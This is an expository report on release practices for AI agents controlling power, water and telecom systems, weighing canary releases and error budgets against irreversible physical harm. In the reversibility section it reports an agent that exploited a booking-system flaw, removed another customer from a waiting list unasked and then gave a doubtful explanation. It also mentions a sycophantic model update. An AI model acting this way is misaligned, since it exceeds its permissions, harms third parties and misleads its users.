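# Release and testing practices for autonomous AI agents acting on critical infrastructure

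## AI agents and the systems behind essential services

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step instruction. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would interrupt essential services such as power, water, transport or communications. Grid operators, phone companies and water utilities have started using AI agents in these systems. Most of the agents read data and give advice, but some automated systems already change settings on live equipment.

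Companies often release ordinary software in small, frequent updates and fix the remaining faults quickly as they show up in use. Whether this approach is safe for an agent that can shut a valve or disconnect a power line depends a good deal on the agent's components, the systems it connects to, and how much people let it do on its own.

### The parts of an agent, and what counts as a release

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model by itself only produces text, so a surrounding program gives it tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a sensor, running a simulation or sending a command. The model receives a task and some data and writes a request for a tool. The program runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This loop repeats until the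 task is done. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work and look up information in documents (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*).

Nothing in this loop guarantees a physically sensible answer. Rojas and colleagues point out that a language model has no built-in way to enforce the laws of electricity or the heat limit of a power line, and that its wrong numbers read just as fluently as its right ones. When they tested the scheduling of electric-car charging, a language model working alone left roughly eight or nine times as much demand unmet as an agent that called a conventional optimisation program. There is also the matter of randomness. Developers usually build some of it into a language model's output, so the same input can bring different answers, as nine security agencies from seven countries note in CISA's *Principles for the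 Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

Suppose a city water utility has an AI agent that makes 200 changes a day to pump and valve settings, which is about one every seven minutes, or 73,000 a year. The agent is meant to keep pressure and tank levels within bounds while doing as much of the pumping as it can when electricity is cheap. It consists of a model bought from an AI company, a prompt (the standing written instructions) that contains the operating rules, tools for forecasting demand and sending new settings, permissions for certain pumps and valves, and data on tank levels, weather and electricity prices.

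A release is any change that can alter what a deployed agent does, including changes to its model, prompt, tools, permissions or data feeds. The AI company may install a newer model. A supervisor may add a sentence to the prompt asking for lower energy bills. An engineer may swap the forecasting tool, or give the agent permission to run one more pumping station. The weather service may start to report rainfall in inches instead of millimetres. Most software teams would call the new model a release, and many would overlook the change to the weather feed, but either could lead the agent to drain a tank it should have filled.

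A utility may get some of these changes without asking for them. CISA and its partners note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They want operators to insist that vendors disclose such features and let operators turn them off.

### From field devices to office networks

Engineers divide a utility's computers into information technology (IT) and operational technology (OT). IT handles office work such as billing, email and staff records, while OT is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. An IT failure usually damages data or disrupts office work, but an OT failure can cause physical damage, such as a flooded street.

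The Purdue Model is the usual way to describe how the two fit together. It sorts devices and networks into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The table follows the version that CISA and its partners use. For each level, it gives one of their examples of AI and adds an illustration from a water utility.

| Level | What sits there | At a water utility | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
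| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move things | Pressure gauges, pump motors, valves | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small rugged computers that regulate one process | The controller that holds a pump at its set speed | A small model on the controller spots local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and software for watching and steering a process, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) | The operator's display for one pumping station | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
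| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems covering a whole site or region, including archives of past readings | Years of flow and pressure records | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Billing, planning, purchasing | Agents and language models help with business processes |

According to CISA, the predictive models in the table typically work at levels 0 to 3, while the language models stay at levels 4 and 5, perhaps with data exported from the OT network. The agencies favor this separation and recommend pushing data out of the OT network so that an AI system needs no lasting connection into it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" on that network.

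The hypothetical water agent does not follow this pattern. It is built around a language model, and its settings pass through the supervisory software at level 2 to the controllers at level 1, which drive the pumps. The agencies are wary of this sort of arrangement, so it is a fair test of whether any release practice could make it acceptable.

### Four degrees of authority

An agent's place in the hierarchy determines what it could reach, but not what it is allowed to do there. Four degrees of authority cover most cases.

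An agent that only reads data might summarise last night's pressure readings. An agent that advises might recommend slowing a pump, and an operator then makes the change or ignores the suggestion. An agent that acts after approval prepares the command and sends it once a person has agreed. An agent that acts alone sends the command without approval, and people learn of it only if they check a screen or a log. The water agent makes its 200 daily changes alone.

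These degrees apply to particular actions more than to an agent as a whole. A water agent could change pump speeds on its own but still need approval to close a main valve. It also matters whether a limit is enforced technically or only written down. An agent that is instructed to advise, but holds a password that lets it send commands, has more authority than its instructions suggest.

The word "autonomous" leaves the degree of autonomy unclear, because vendors also use it for an agent that starts work without being prompted, even though such an agent may only write a report.

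### Where agents stood in 2026

The AI agents in live use on power grids mostly gave advice. The best-documented case is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Owners of power plants and lines send CAISO requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and its staff check each one because a mistake can cause trouble later in real-time operation. In 2025 CAISO began trying out a language-model assistant for this work. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised at the time that the assistant's suggestions would remain advisory and that operators would keep the final decision.

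The trial has since become a working system. According to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, it goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers still make the decisions. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the software with CAISO, so the claims warrant some caution, though a CAISO adviser presented the results. The eight-minute run does not replace all of the roughly 40 hours that analysts across several teams spend on each day's outages. Part of the system is what Khuhro calls autonomous agents. Events can trigger them without a person asking, but they only analyse, monitor and advise.

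Other grid projects are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, has a public demonstration of an assistant that explains grid alarms, and EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) lists "basic suggested actions" among the assistant's latest additions. Another EPRI tool drafts a scope of work for a planning study, waits for an engineer to approve it, and then sets agents to run the simulations. These agents act once approved, but a mistake affects only the simulation. Slides in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), show a similar arrangement, in which agents propose remedies for a strained grid, simulate them and write a report for a person to review. In Europe, Eurelectric's *Enline agentic AI grid operator assistant* describes a product that takes about 12 months to go from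 kick-off, through a pilot in assisted operation, to full commercial rollout.

Research prototypes go further, with mixed results. Rojas and colleagues built an agent to bring simulated grids back within their operating limits. It fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by about half. That would be useful to an engineer who checks the output, but it falls far short of what would justify letting the agent act unsupervised on a real grid.

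*Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, also reports that the industry's use of AI is growing quickly in forecasting and planning, but that there is little autonomous control in real time because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Inadequate record-keeping also holds utilities back. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why. Regulators also lack information about how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The present caution may not last, because the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real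 time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

Phone networks have gone further. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that T-Mobile's chief technology officer told an industry congress that the US operator's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026. The software was changing live infrastructure at a scale no operator could approve item by item. The example is weaker evidence about AI agents, because phone companies had automatic antenna adjustment long before they had language models.

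T-Mobile is not typical either. The industry association TM Forum grades networks' autonomy on a scale that runs up to Level 5. According to the events company Informa Connect, AI mainly monitors and recommends at Level 2, while a Level 4 network adjusts and repairs itself with minimal human intervention. Research by IBM and TM Forum found an average level of 1.9, according to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, puts today's networks at Level 2 or 3. TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value* describes agents that diagnose a fault and start the repair without a person, but its example is a proof of concept.

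The water sector is behind both, at least on the public evidence, which is mostly vendors' announcements. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* announces a product, launched in June 2026, that works alongside a plant's existing controls and keeps learning as it optimises them. The announcement doesn't establish that any plant is using it. Software that keeps learning complicates release practice because its behaviour can change without anyone issuing a new version. The agents in Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* are for decision support and, according to the title, still in development. Charlotte Water, a utility in North Carolina, has drawn up a framework for AI with its employees, and Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues that the framework now needs an operational test. The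 hypothetical utility, with its 200 unsupervised changes a day, is well ahead of all these examples.

Cloud operations are harder to place because they have no shared scale like TM Forum's. Software already controls nearly everything an agent might change, such as the number of running servers or the route traffic takes. An operator can therefore move an agent from advising to acting just by granting a permission, with no new equipment and perhaps no visible project. The consequences can still be widespread because so many other organisations rely on a handful of cloud companies.

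### Why a pumping station is not a website

The obvious difference is the stakes. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that a failed AI model at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility could leave people without power or water. Physical equipment also makes lasting damage much easier to cause. If the water agent closes a large valve too quickly, a pressure wave travels back along the pipe and can crack it, and reopening the valve does not mend the pipe. This is partly a difference of degree, since a website can also lose records for good and many antenna adjustments are easy to reverse.

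The equipment is often old, too. CISA and its partners warn that many OT sites rely on devices that lack standard data formats and have little computing power, which makes it hard to supply an AI system with good data. These limits probably also make it hard to build a faithful copy of the site for testing, which the agencies recommend where possible.

An AI agent can be too slow for some tasks. The devices that cut off a faulty power line act within a fraction of a second, while a language model may need several seconds to answer. Timing requirements vary a lot by sector and matter most when the AI is part of the control process itself. The water agent has about seven minutes between changes, which is enough time to plan the night's pumping but too long to respond to a pressure surge. CISA and its partners cite speed, along with safety, as a reason to limit AI control of OT without a human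 in the loop.

The service also has to run continuously. A website can go down for an hour at night, but a city's water has to keep flowing while the utility installs a new version of its agent. The new version therefore takes over pumps that are already running, with the tanks at whatever level the old version left them.

Essential services depend on one another. Pumps need electricity, and operators need communications to see what distant pumps are doing. AI adds a circular dependency, as Pendleton and colleagues describe, because it is becoming essential to running power and communications networks, and its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. If a water utility's agent runs in a data centre in another city, a regional power cut could stop half the pumps and cut the connection to the agent at the same time, leaving operators to run the system without it.

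## Rapid release in ordinary software and the argument that it is safe

Until the early 2010s, many companies released new versions of their software about once a year. A release could take hundreds of error-prone manual steps and still end in chaos, so nobody dared to do it more often, Gene Kim recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Kim worked on the surveys that grew into the research programme DORA. Some web companies released much more often, and by 2015, according to Kim, Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day.

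Such numbers are achieved through continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release at any moment by automating the path from the developer to the live service. Its defenders think it is both safer and faster than older methods. If they are right, and if their reasons also apply to AI agents, a water utility might do well to update its agent this way.

### How a change reaches users

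Suppose a developer at an online shop rewrites the code that works out delivery charges. A colleague reads and approves the change, and a server builds a new version of the site. The server then runs perhaps several thousand automated tests. One might place an imaginary order for two books and check that delivery comes to $5. If a test fails, the new version is not released.

After a new version passes its tests, the team first releases it to a small part of the live site, a step called a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a share of real traffic to the new version (the canary) for a limited time while the rest stays on the old version (the control). The team compares the two before releasing the new version more widely.

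In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it handles. If only 5% of visitors get that version, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. This limits the harm to visitors but also makes the fault hard to see in figures for the whole site, so the monitoring software has to count errors for each version separately. When the canary is clearly doing worse than the control, the software can halt the release automatically or call an engineer.

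A canary has to run long enough to cover a representative sample of user activity, and a trial at three in the morning won't show how the new version performs during the evening peak. Frequent releases limit the time available. Google advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping trials make each other's results harder to interpret, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. Google also suggests watching no more than about a dozen measurements, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Engineers learn to ignore a noisy canary process because it raises false alarms.

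Feature flags, which are switches in the program that turn one feature on or off for particular users, give finer control. The shop can install its new delivery code with the flag off, turn it on for its own staff, then for 1% of customers, and eventually for everyone. If something goes wrong, an engineer can turn the flag off in seconds without installing anything.

The team keeps monitoring the new version after it has reached everyone. If failed requests or slow pages become more common, the team returns to the previous version, which is called a rollback. Without that option, developers would have to find the fault, write a fix and release it while the site was still failing.

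### The error budget

A team that works this way needs to decide how much failure it will accept. Google's engineers use an error budget. They first set a target for availability, which is the share of the time that a service works properly, and the budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = 1 − availability target

A service with a 99.9% availability target can fail for 0.1% of the time. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so it can fail for 43.2 of them. With a 99.99% target, it can fail for only about 4.3 minutes.

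According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, developers can release more or less freely while some of the error budget remains. Once they have used it up, releases stop until the service regains some of the budget or the month ends, except for urgent fixes for security or for whatever is causing the errors. Everyday background faults also count against the budget, so an unlucky month leaves less room for new features.

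Partial failures use up the budget more slowly than complete outages. An hour in which 20% of requests fail uses as much as 12 minutes of complete outage, more than a quarter of the monthly budget of 43.2 minutes. The same fault in a 5% canary uses 0.6 minutes. A team could make that mistake 72 times in a month before using up the budget, which is a large part of why frequent releases fit within it.

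Roth (2015) calls the scheme an "unreliability budget" and presents it as a way to settle a standing dispute. Developers want to ship new features, but the engineers who keep the service running have reason to resist, since most of Google's outages come from deploying a change. With a budget, both groups can look at the same number.

Using that number to measure harm assumes that 43 one-minute failures are as bad as one 43-minute failure, and that a failure is over once the service works again. Both assumptions are close enough to true for an online shop.

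### Why defenders think frequent releases are safer

Google Cloud (2018) also lists software rollouts among the top sources of outages, and if changes cause most outages, fewer changes should mean fewer outages. Defenders of rapid release answer that delayed changes pile up and go out together, and that a large release is harder to repair than the same changes released one at a time.

Part of the reason is that small releases make faults easier to diagnose. If the shop's checkout breaks minutes after a release that contained one change, the developer knows where to look. If the release contained 50 changes, any of them could be at fault, or any of the 1,225 possible pairs could contain two changes that work separately but clash with each other. Rolling back a small release also discards fewer good changes, whereas a shop that rolls back 50 changes because one is bad loses the other 49 too.

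Frequent releases also give a team practice, so one that releases every day has already fixed most of the problems in its process. A team that releases once a year uses its rollback procedure about once a year, probably with some staff who have never done it before.

Testing also misses some faults because, Google argues, a test environment never quite matches the live service and tests don't cover everything that could happen. For example, customers paste odd characters into address forms or leave a shopping basket open for three weeks. Some faults will get through however long the team delays a release, so it may as well find them a few at a time, with only a few users affected, and release the repairs quickly.

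A hypothetical example shows how frequent releases can cause more failures but less downtime. Suppose one team releases once a year, with a 50% chance of a failure that takes two days to repair. Its expected downtime is 24 hours a year. Another team releases on each of 250 working days, and 5% of its releases fail for half an hour. It has 12 or 13 failures a year but only about six hours of downtime. This advantage depends on each failure being short and doing no lasting damage, and a single failure that did lasting damage could eliminate it.

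### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence that teams can have both speed and stability comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), which has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. For more than a decade it ran a yearly survey of people who build and run software. The 2025 survey was open from 13 June to 21 July and drew nearly 5,000 responses from around the world. The researchers also used more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

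DORA measures speed, which it calls throughput, by lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time. It measures instability by the change fail rate and the rework rate. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of respondents in 2025.

| Measure | What it counts | At the better end | At the worse end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from a finished change to live use | Under a day: 24% | Over a month: 15% |
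| Deployment frequency | How often releases go out | At least daily: 23% | Less than monthly: 24% |
| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failed release | Under a day: 57% | Over a week: 15% |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need immediate repair | 4% or less: 17% | Over 16%: 38% |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned fixes | 4% or less: 13% | Over 16%: 47% |

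DORA then sorted the respondents' teams into seven types, using these measures along with others such as burnout and product quality. Two of the types, which make up about 40% of respondents, do well on both speed and stability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth".

The survey shows that fast teams can be stable. It does not establish that releasing faster makes a team more stable, because a team with good engineers and thorough tests might be stable on any schedule. One of the seven types of team, with 15% of respondents, releases more slowly than most and is also stable. But 7% of respondents are in teams that release rarely and are very unstable, so releasing rarely does not guarantee safety.

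The figures also rest on respondents' own estimates. Only 21% of respondents restore service within an hour of a failed release. More important for safety, none of the five measures records how much damage a failure did. A release that breaks a search box counts the same as one that loses a day's orders, provided both need immediate repair. DORA measures how often releases fail and how soon service returns, and largely assumes that the failures are of a kind a company can tolerate.

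AI has complicated the argument that rapid release is safe. DORA surveyed about 3,000 people in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. By 2025, when 90% of respondents used AI at work, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to the extra speed but the systems around them have not. Kim compares the situation to that of someone who has only ever walked at four miles an hour and suddenly has to drive at 50. He recommends faster feedback and more training, and does not suggest slowing down.

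Most of those respondents were using AI as an assistant, and about 61% had never used it in a mode where it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the coding agents that have spread since. Circei (2026) reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that DORA announced in September it would not run the survey this year, so no 2026 edition will cover these agents.

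DORA published a report on the financial returns from AI in May 2026. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the report, states that with AI adoption, incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%, while the change fail rate in the report's model rose from 5% to 6%. These figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per change more than tripled while total incidents rose by 60%, the number of changes must have roughly halved, yet the post describes teams getting through more work. The figures probably come from different groups of companies or use different definitions. They agree with the 2025 survey on the direction of change, but it would be unwise to rely on them for much more.

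The volume of code changes is growing at some companies. The number of monthly changes at Spotify more than doubled with AI-assisted development, which led the company to review its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Anthropic's daily code changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to a company statement in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). At the September rate, if one change in a thousand caused a fault, engineers would have more than 30 faults a day to trace.

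All of this concerns people who use AI to write ordinary software. It is only indirectly relevant to the release of AI agents, in that it suggests the checks around rapid release can fall behind when the pace increases.

### From Facebook's slogan to the AI laboratories

"Move fast and break things" began as an internal motto at Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2012 that a company that never breaks anything is probably not moving fast enough. Two years later Facebook changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", because stopping to fix bugs had been slowing the company down. People now use the old motto mainly to criticize technology companies. It is a rather poor description of continuous delivery, where much of the work goes into limiting what breaks.

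AI laboratories have their own case for releasing early and often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made it most fully, and calls the practice iterative deployment. In 2019 the company released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse. By 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set out a broader argument in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a laboratory cannot foresee everything people will do with a model, so it has to learn from real use. He also argued that society needs time to adjust, which makes a series of modest steps better than one big jump, and that mistakes are better made while the models are still limited and the stakes are fairly low.

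The idea that real use exposes problems that tests miss comes from ordinary software, and an OpenAI release in April 2025 illustrates it. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people and agree with almost anything they told it. The results of the company's tests and a small user trial had looked good. Users complained once the update reached everyone, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

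The part of the argument about society would favour gradual release whether or not faults were easy to fix, because people would need time to get used to a powerful new model even if it had no faults.

The laboratories sell these models, so they benefit commercially from an argument for releasing them. The argument may still be right, and Altman does limit it in his essay, writing that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. The argument covers when a laboratory should offer a model to the public, but not whether a particular customer should connect that model to machinery. A new model that is a modest step for the laboratory could be a large change for a water utility whose agent runs on it.

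### The argument as five premises

Defenders of rapid release seldom set out their reasoning formally. Put together, it seems to need five premises:

1. One bad release does little harm.
2. The harm shows quickly.
3. The team can undo the harm.
4. The small trial resembles full use.
5. What the team tested is what runs.

If all five hold, a team can safely release small updates often and repair what breaks. A rough formula shows how they fit together:

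harm ≈ activity exposed per hour × share that goes wrong × hours until reversal + lasting damage

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, and the new delivery code spoils a fifth of the orders it handles. A 5% canary exposes 50 orders an hour to the new code. If the team notices the problem and rolls back within 20 minutes, the harm is 50 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about three spoiled orders, few enough for the shop to apologise to each customer. Without the canary, about 67 orders would be spoiled in the same time. The first three premises keep the quantities in this formula small, and the other two give the team grounds to trust its tests and its canary.

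**One bad release does little harm.** Teams that release rapidly expect some releases to fail and learn from the failures, which works only if no single failure bankrupts the company or kills someone. On a website, a bad release usually causes an error page, a lost order or an annoyed customer, and the canary limits how many users are affected. There are exceptions even in office computing, such as the CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of Windows machines in July 2024.

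**The harm shows quickly.** A canary protects the other 95% of visitors only if the fault turns up before the trial ends. If no problem has appeared by then, the team releases the new version to everyone. Websites are well suited to this because most requests succeed or fail within a second or two, and a busy site collects thousands of results in a few minutes. Some faults are silent, though. If the shop's new code charges too little for delivery, no request fails and sales may even go up, so the canary will appear successful until someone checks the accounts.

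**The team can undo the harm.** Noticing a fault early helps much less if the damage is permanent. Rolling back a website's software usually fixes most of the problem, because the next visitor sees the old delivery charge. The shop can refund customers who paid too much and restore damaged records from a backup. It cannot take back a leaked list of customers' addresses, which is one reason web companies tend to be stricter about changes that affect personal data.

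**The small trial resembles full use.** The team uses the canary as a sample to predict what will happen to everyone. If the shop has a million visitors a day, a 5% canary gives it 50,000 people picked at random, who will be much like the other 950,000. What one visitor does rarely affects another. The prediction can still be wrong, because a version that runs smoothly with 5% of the traffic may slow down or fail with all of it, and a very rare fault may not appear among 50,000 people. Google also warns about parts that the canary and the control share. If the new version slows down a database that both use, the control will look as bad as the canary and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

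**What the team tested is what runs.** Test results are evidence about one version of the software with particular settings. If the team installs something slightly different, or the software changes afterwards, the results may no longer apply. Google wants builds to be reproducible, so that the same source code gives the same program whenever it is built. Settings and outside services are the weak spot, and Google lists changes to either among the things that can cause an outage. Careful teams therefore put a new setting through the same canary as new code.

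It also helps that a conventional program produces the same output when given the same input, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out. If the delivery code charges $5 for two books in the test, it will charge $5 for the same order on the live site. An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next because of the randomness in a language model's output, according to the paper.

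## Whether harm can be noticed, contained and undone in time

Suppose the water utility installs a new version of its agent at noon and discovers at two o'clock that it is making bad decisions. An engineer can restore the old version in a minute or so. By then the new one has made about 17 changes to pumps and valves, and the rollback leaves all of them in place. The old version takes over a system with one tank nearly empty, another about to overflow and possibly a cracked main.

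This casts doubt on the first three premises of the argument for rapid release, which are that one bad release does little harm, that the harm shows quickly, and that the team can undo it. A rollback would fix most of the trouble on a website but may fix very little at a utility, so the utility has to ask what it would take to repair the harm from each kind of action.

### What a rollback leaves behind

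The Columbia University computer scientist Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that when an agent edits a database, sends an email or starts a card payment, the change may be impossible to undo, and people may take hours or days to notice a mistake. The water agent makes 400 changes in two days.

Some of those changes matter much less than others. The table sorts actions by what it takes to correct them and gives hypothetical examples from three kinds of system.

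| System | Reversible | Repairable at a cost | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Changing a customer's tariff when the old one is on record | Deleting a month of meter readings that staff can restore from a backup | Sending customers' addresses to a stranger |
| Electrical switching | Taking a spare line out of service and putting it back | Blacking out a district that takes hours to reconnect | Making a line live while a repair crew is touching it |
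| Water treatment | Setting a dosing pump too low and correcting it within a minute | Filling a tank with badly treated water that staff then have to drain | Supplying badly treated water that people drink |

Rapid release suits the actions in the first column. If an agent tilts a phone antenna the wrong way, dropped calls increase within minutes and a command tilts it back. For the second column, a company can at least compare the cost of repairs with the benefit of faster updates. Finding faults in use is not a sensible safety method for the third column, because the faults are discovered only after harm that can't be undone. Human operators also take irreversible actions, but nobody proposes training them by letting them energize a power line to find out whether someone is touching it.

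Even a reversible action can be hard to reverse in practice. Suppose the utility has a perfect log of the 17 bad changes and the setting that each one replaced. Restoring the old settings, last change first, would return the pumps to where they were at noon, but demand and tank levels have changed since then. A pump speed that was right at noon might now overfill a tank. Operators would have to work out new settings to bring the network to a safe state, which takes longer than restoring the old ones and leaves room for new mistakes.

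An action's place in the table can also change over time. The water examples all begin with the same low setting on a dosing pump, but they differ in how far the water has travelled before someone corrects the setting.

Whether harm can be undone also depends on the agent's own access. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) describes a case in Australia in August 2026. The user, who works for an AI company, asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from the waiting list for an earlier class, which the user had not asked for, and then could not put them back.

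*Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) reports that when the user asked about the other customer's removal, the assistant said it had been testing its capabilities and could not restore the customer's place. The testing explanation deserves little weight, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent meets its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant, and confirms that the agent could not reverse the removal.

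The gym's staff could presumably have added the customer again, but the same lopsided access could easily arise in critical infrastructure. A utility's agent might be able to close a valve but not reopen it, perhaps because an engineer allowed only field crews to open the valve so that nobody would do it by accident. Before granting any permission, the utility could check, for each command, whether the agent also holds the command that reverses it.

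### The timing condition

For anything short of irreversible harm, safety depends on whether people or machines can correct the mistake soon enough. The condition is:

time to notice + time to decide + time to recover < time to serious harm

Timing starts with the harmful action, which may come well before the first alarm. Recovery ends when the equipment is back in a safe state, so reinstalling the old software is only part of recovery, and often the shortest part. All four times vary from case to case, and a condition that holds on average can still fail quite often, so a cautious utility would compare slow values on the left with a fast value on the right.

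Suppose the water agent also controls the pumps that add chlorine, and a new version adds too little. The water spends six hours in a storage tank before it reaches the first houses. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, because the laboratory has to grow the bacteria first. If the utility relies on these tests, people will have been drinking the water for about 18 hours before anyone notices the problem.

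Now suppose the same bad release occurs, and the only change is that the utility has an instrument that measures chlorine as the water enters the tank. Staff notice the problem in 10 minutes, spend 20 deciding what to do and need an hour to correct the dose and treat the tank. The total is 90 minutes, well under six hours.

Monitoring lets staff notice harm quickly only if it does not share a fault with the system it monitors. The agent may be adding too little chlorine because the instrument that measures chlorine reads too high. Staff who rely on the same instrument will then think the water is fine, and the utility will have to wait for laboratory results to discover the problem.

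### Ohio, August 2003: nobody knew that the alarms had stopped

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the northeastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. Although no AI agent caused it, the case is useful here because the official inquiry reconstructed, almost minute by minute, how long the operators took to notice a problem.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, lost its alarms shortly after 14:14 on August 14, 2003. The alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Most of the control system kept working and still collected accurate measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to know which measurements to check. Nothing in the system was set up to warn them that the alarms had failed, so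 they could not tell from the lack of alarms whether the grid was healthy.

At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed, and the software moved automatically to a backup server. It was still stalled, so the backup failed 13 minutes later. Some charts on the control room wall kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading. The company's IT staff received automatic pages about the servers and restarted the main one at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed that everything was running, so they thought they had fixed it. They did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen.

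Meanwhile, between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant phoned to report trouble, but the operators mostly concluded that the problem was somewhere else because their own screens showed nothing wrong. At 15:42 one of the operators finally told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating.

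The last chance to prevent the wider blackout passed at 16:05:57, when another major line, Sammis-Star, shut off. The inquiry found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts before then.

Serious harm came about 60 minutes after the first of the three lines was lost, when Sammis-Star was also lost. It took 36 of those minutes to notice the problem, which left 24 to decide and recover. FirstEnergy never reached a decision. It had no automatic scheme for shedding load and few switches that would let its operators disconnect customers quickly from the control room, so it is doubtful that 24 minutes would have been enough anyway. According to the inquiry's model, cutting up to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service, but half an hour later the cut would have had to be 50% larger.

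The only way to restore the alarms was to shut down and restart the entire control system. FirstEnergy's IT staff discussed this with the operators after 15:42, but the operators thought the grid was too precarious to lose the rest of their displays for an unknown length of time. The company restarted the system early the next morning, and the alarms worked again. A team that plans to roll back an agent in an emergency could face the same choice, because an emergency that requires replacing the agent may also be when the plant most needs it running.

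NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the electricity industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and remarks that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". Blaming the software would also be too simple, because FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before and the company had not arranged for anyone to find out when it failed again.

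The premise that harm shows quickly therefore assumes that the monitoring is working. A canary release makes this weakness worse in one respect, because the team continues the rollout when it sees no bad signals. If the feed from a water tank freezes at 70% full, the agent will keep acting on that figure, and the team will see a steady tank and what looks like a successful trial. This is one of the easier problems to fix. A monitor can send a test signal every minute, so that a missing signal triggers an alarm.

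### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: 84 seconds

FirstEnergy's operators would have had an hour to respond if they had known about the problem. On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had working instruments and were already dealing with a disturbance, but they had less than a minute and a half once the voltage began its final rise. No AI agent caused the blackout that followed, either. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it in *28 April 2025 Blackout* to several interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants that disconnected in quick succession.

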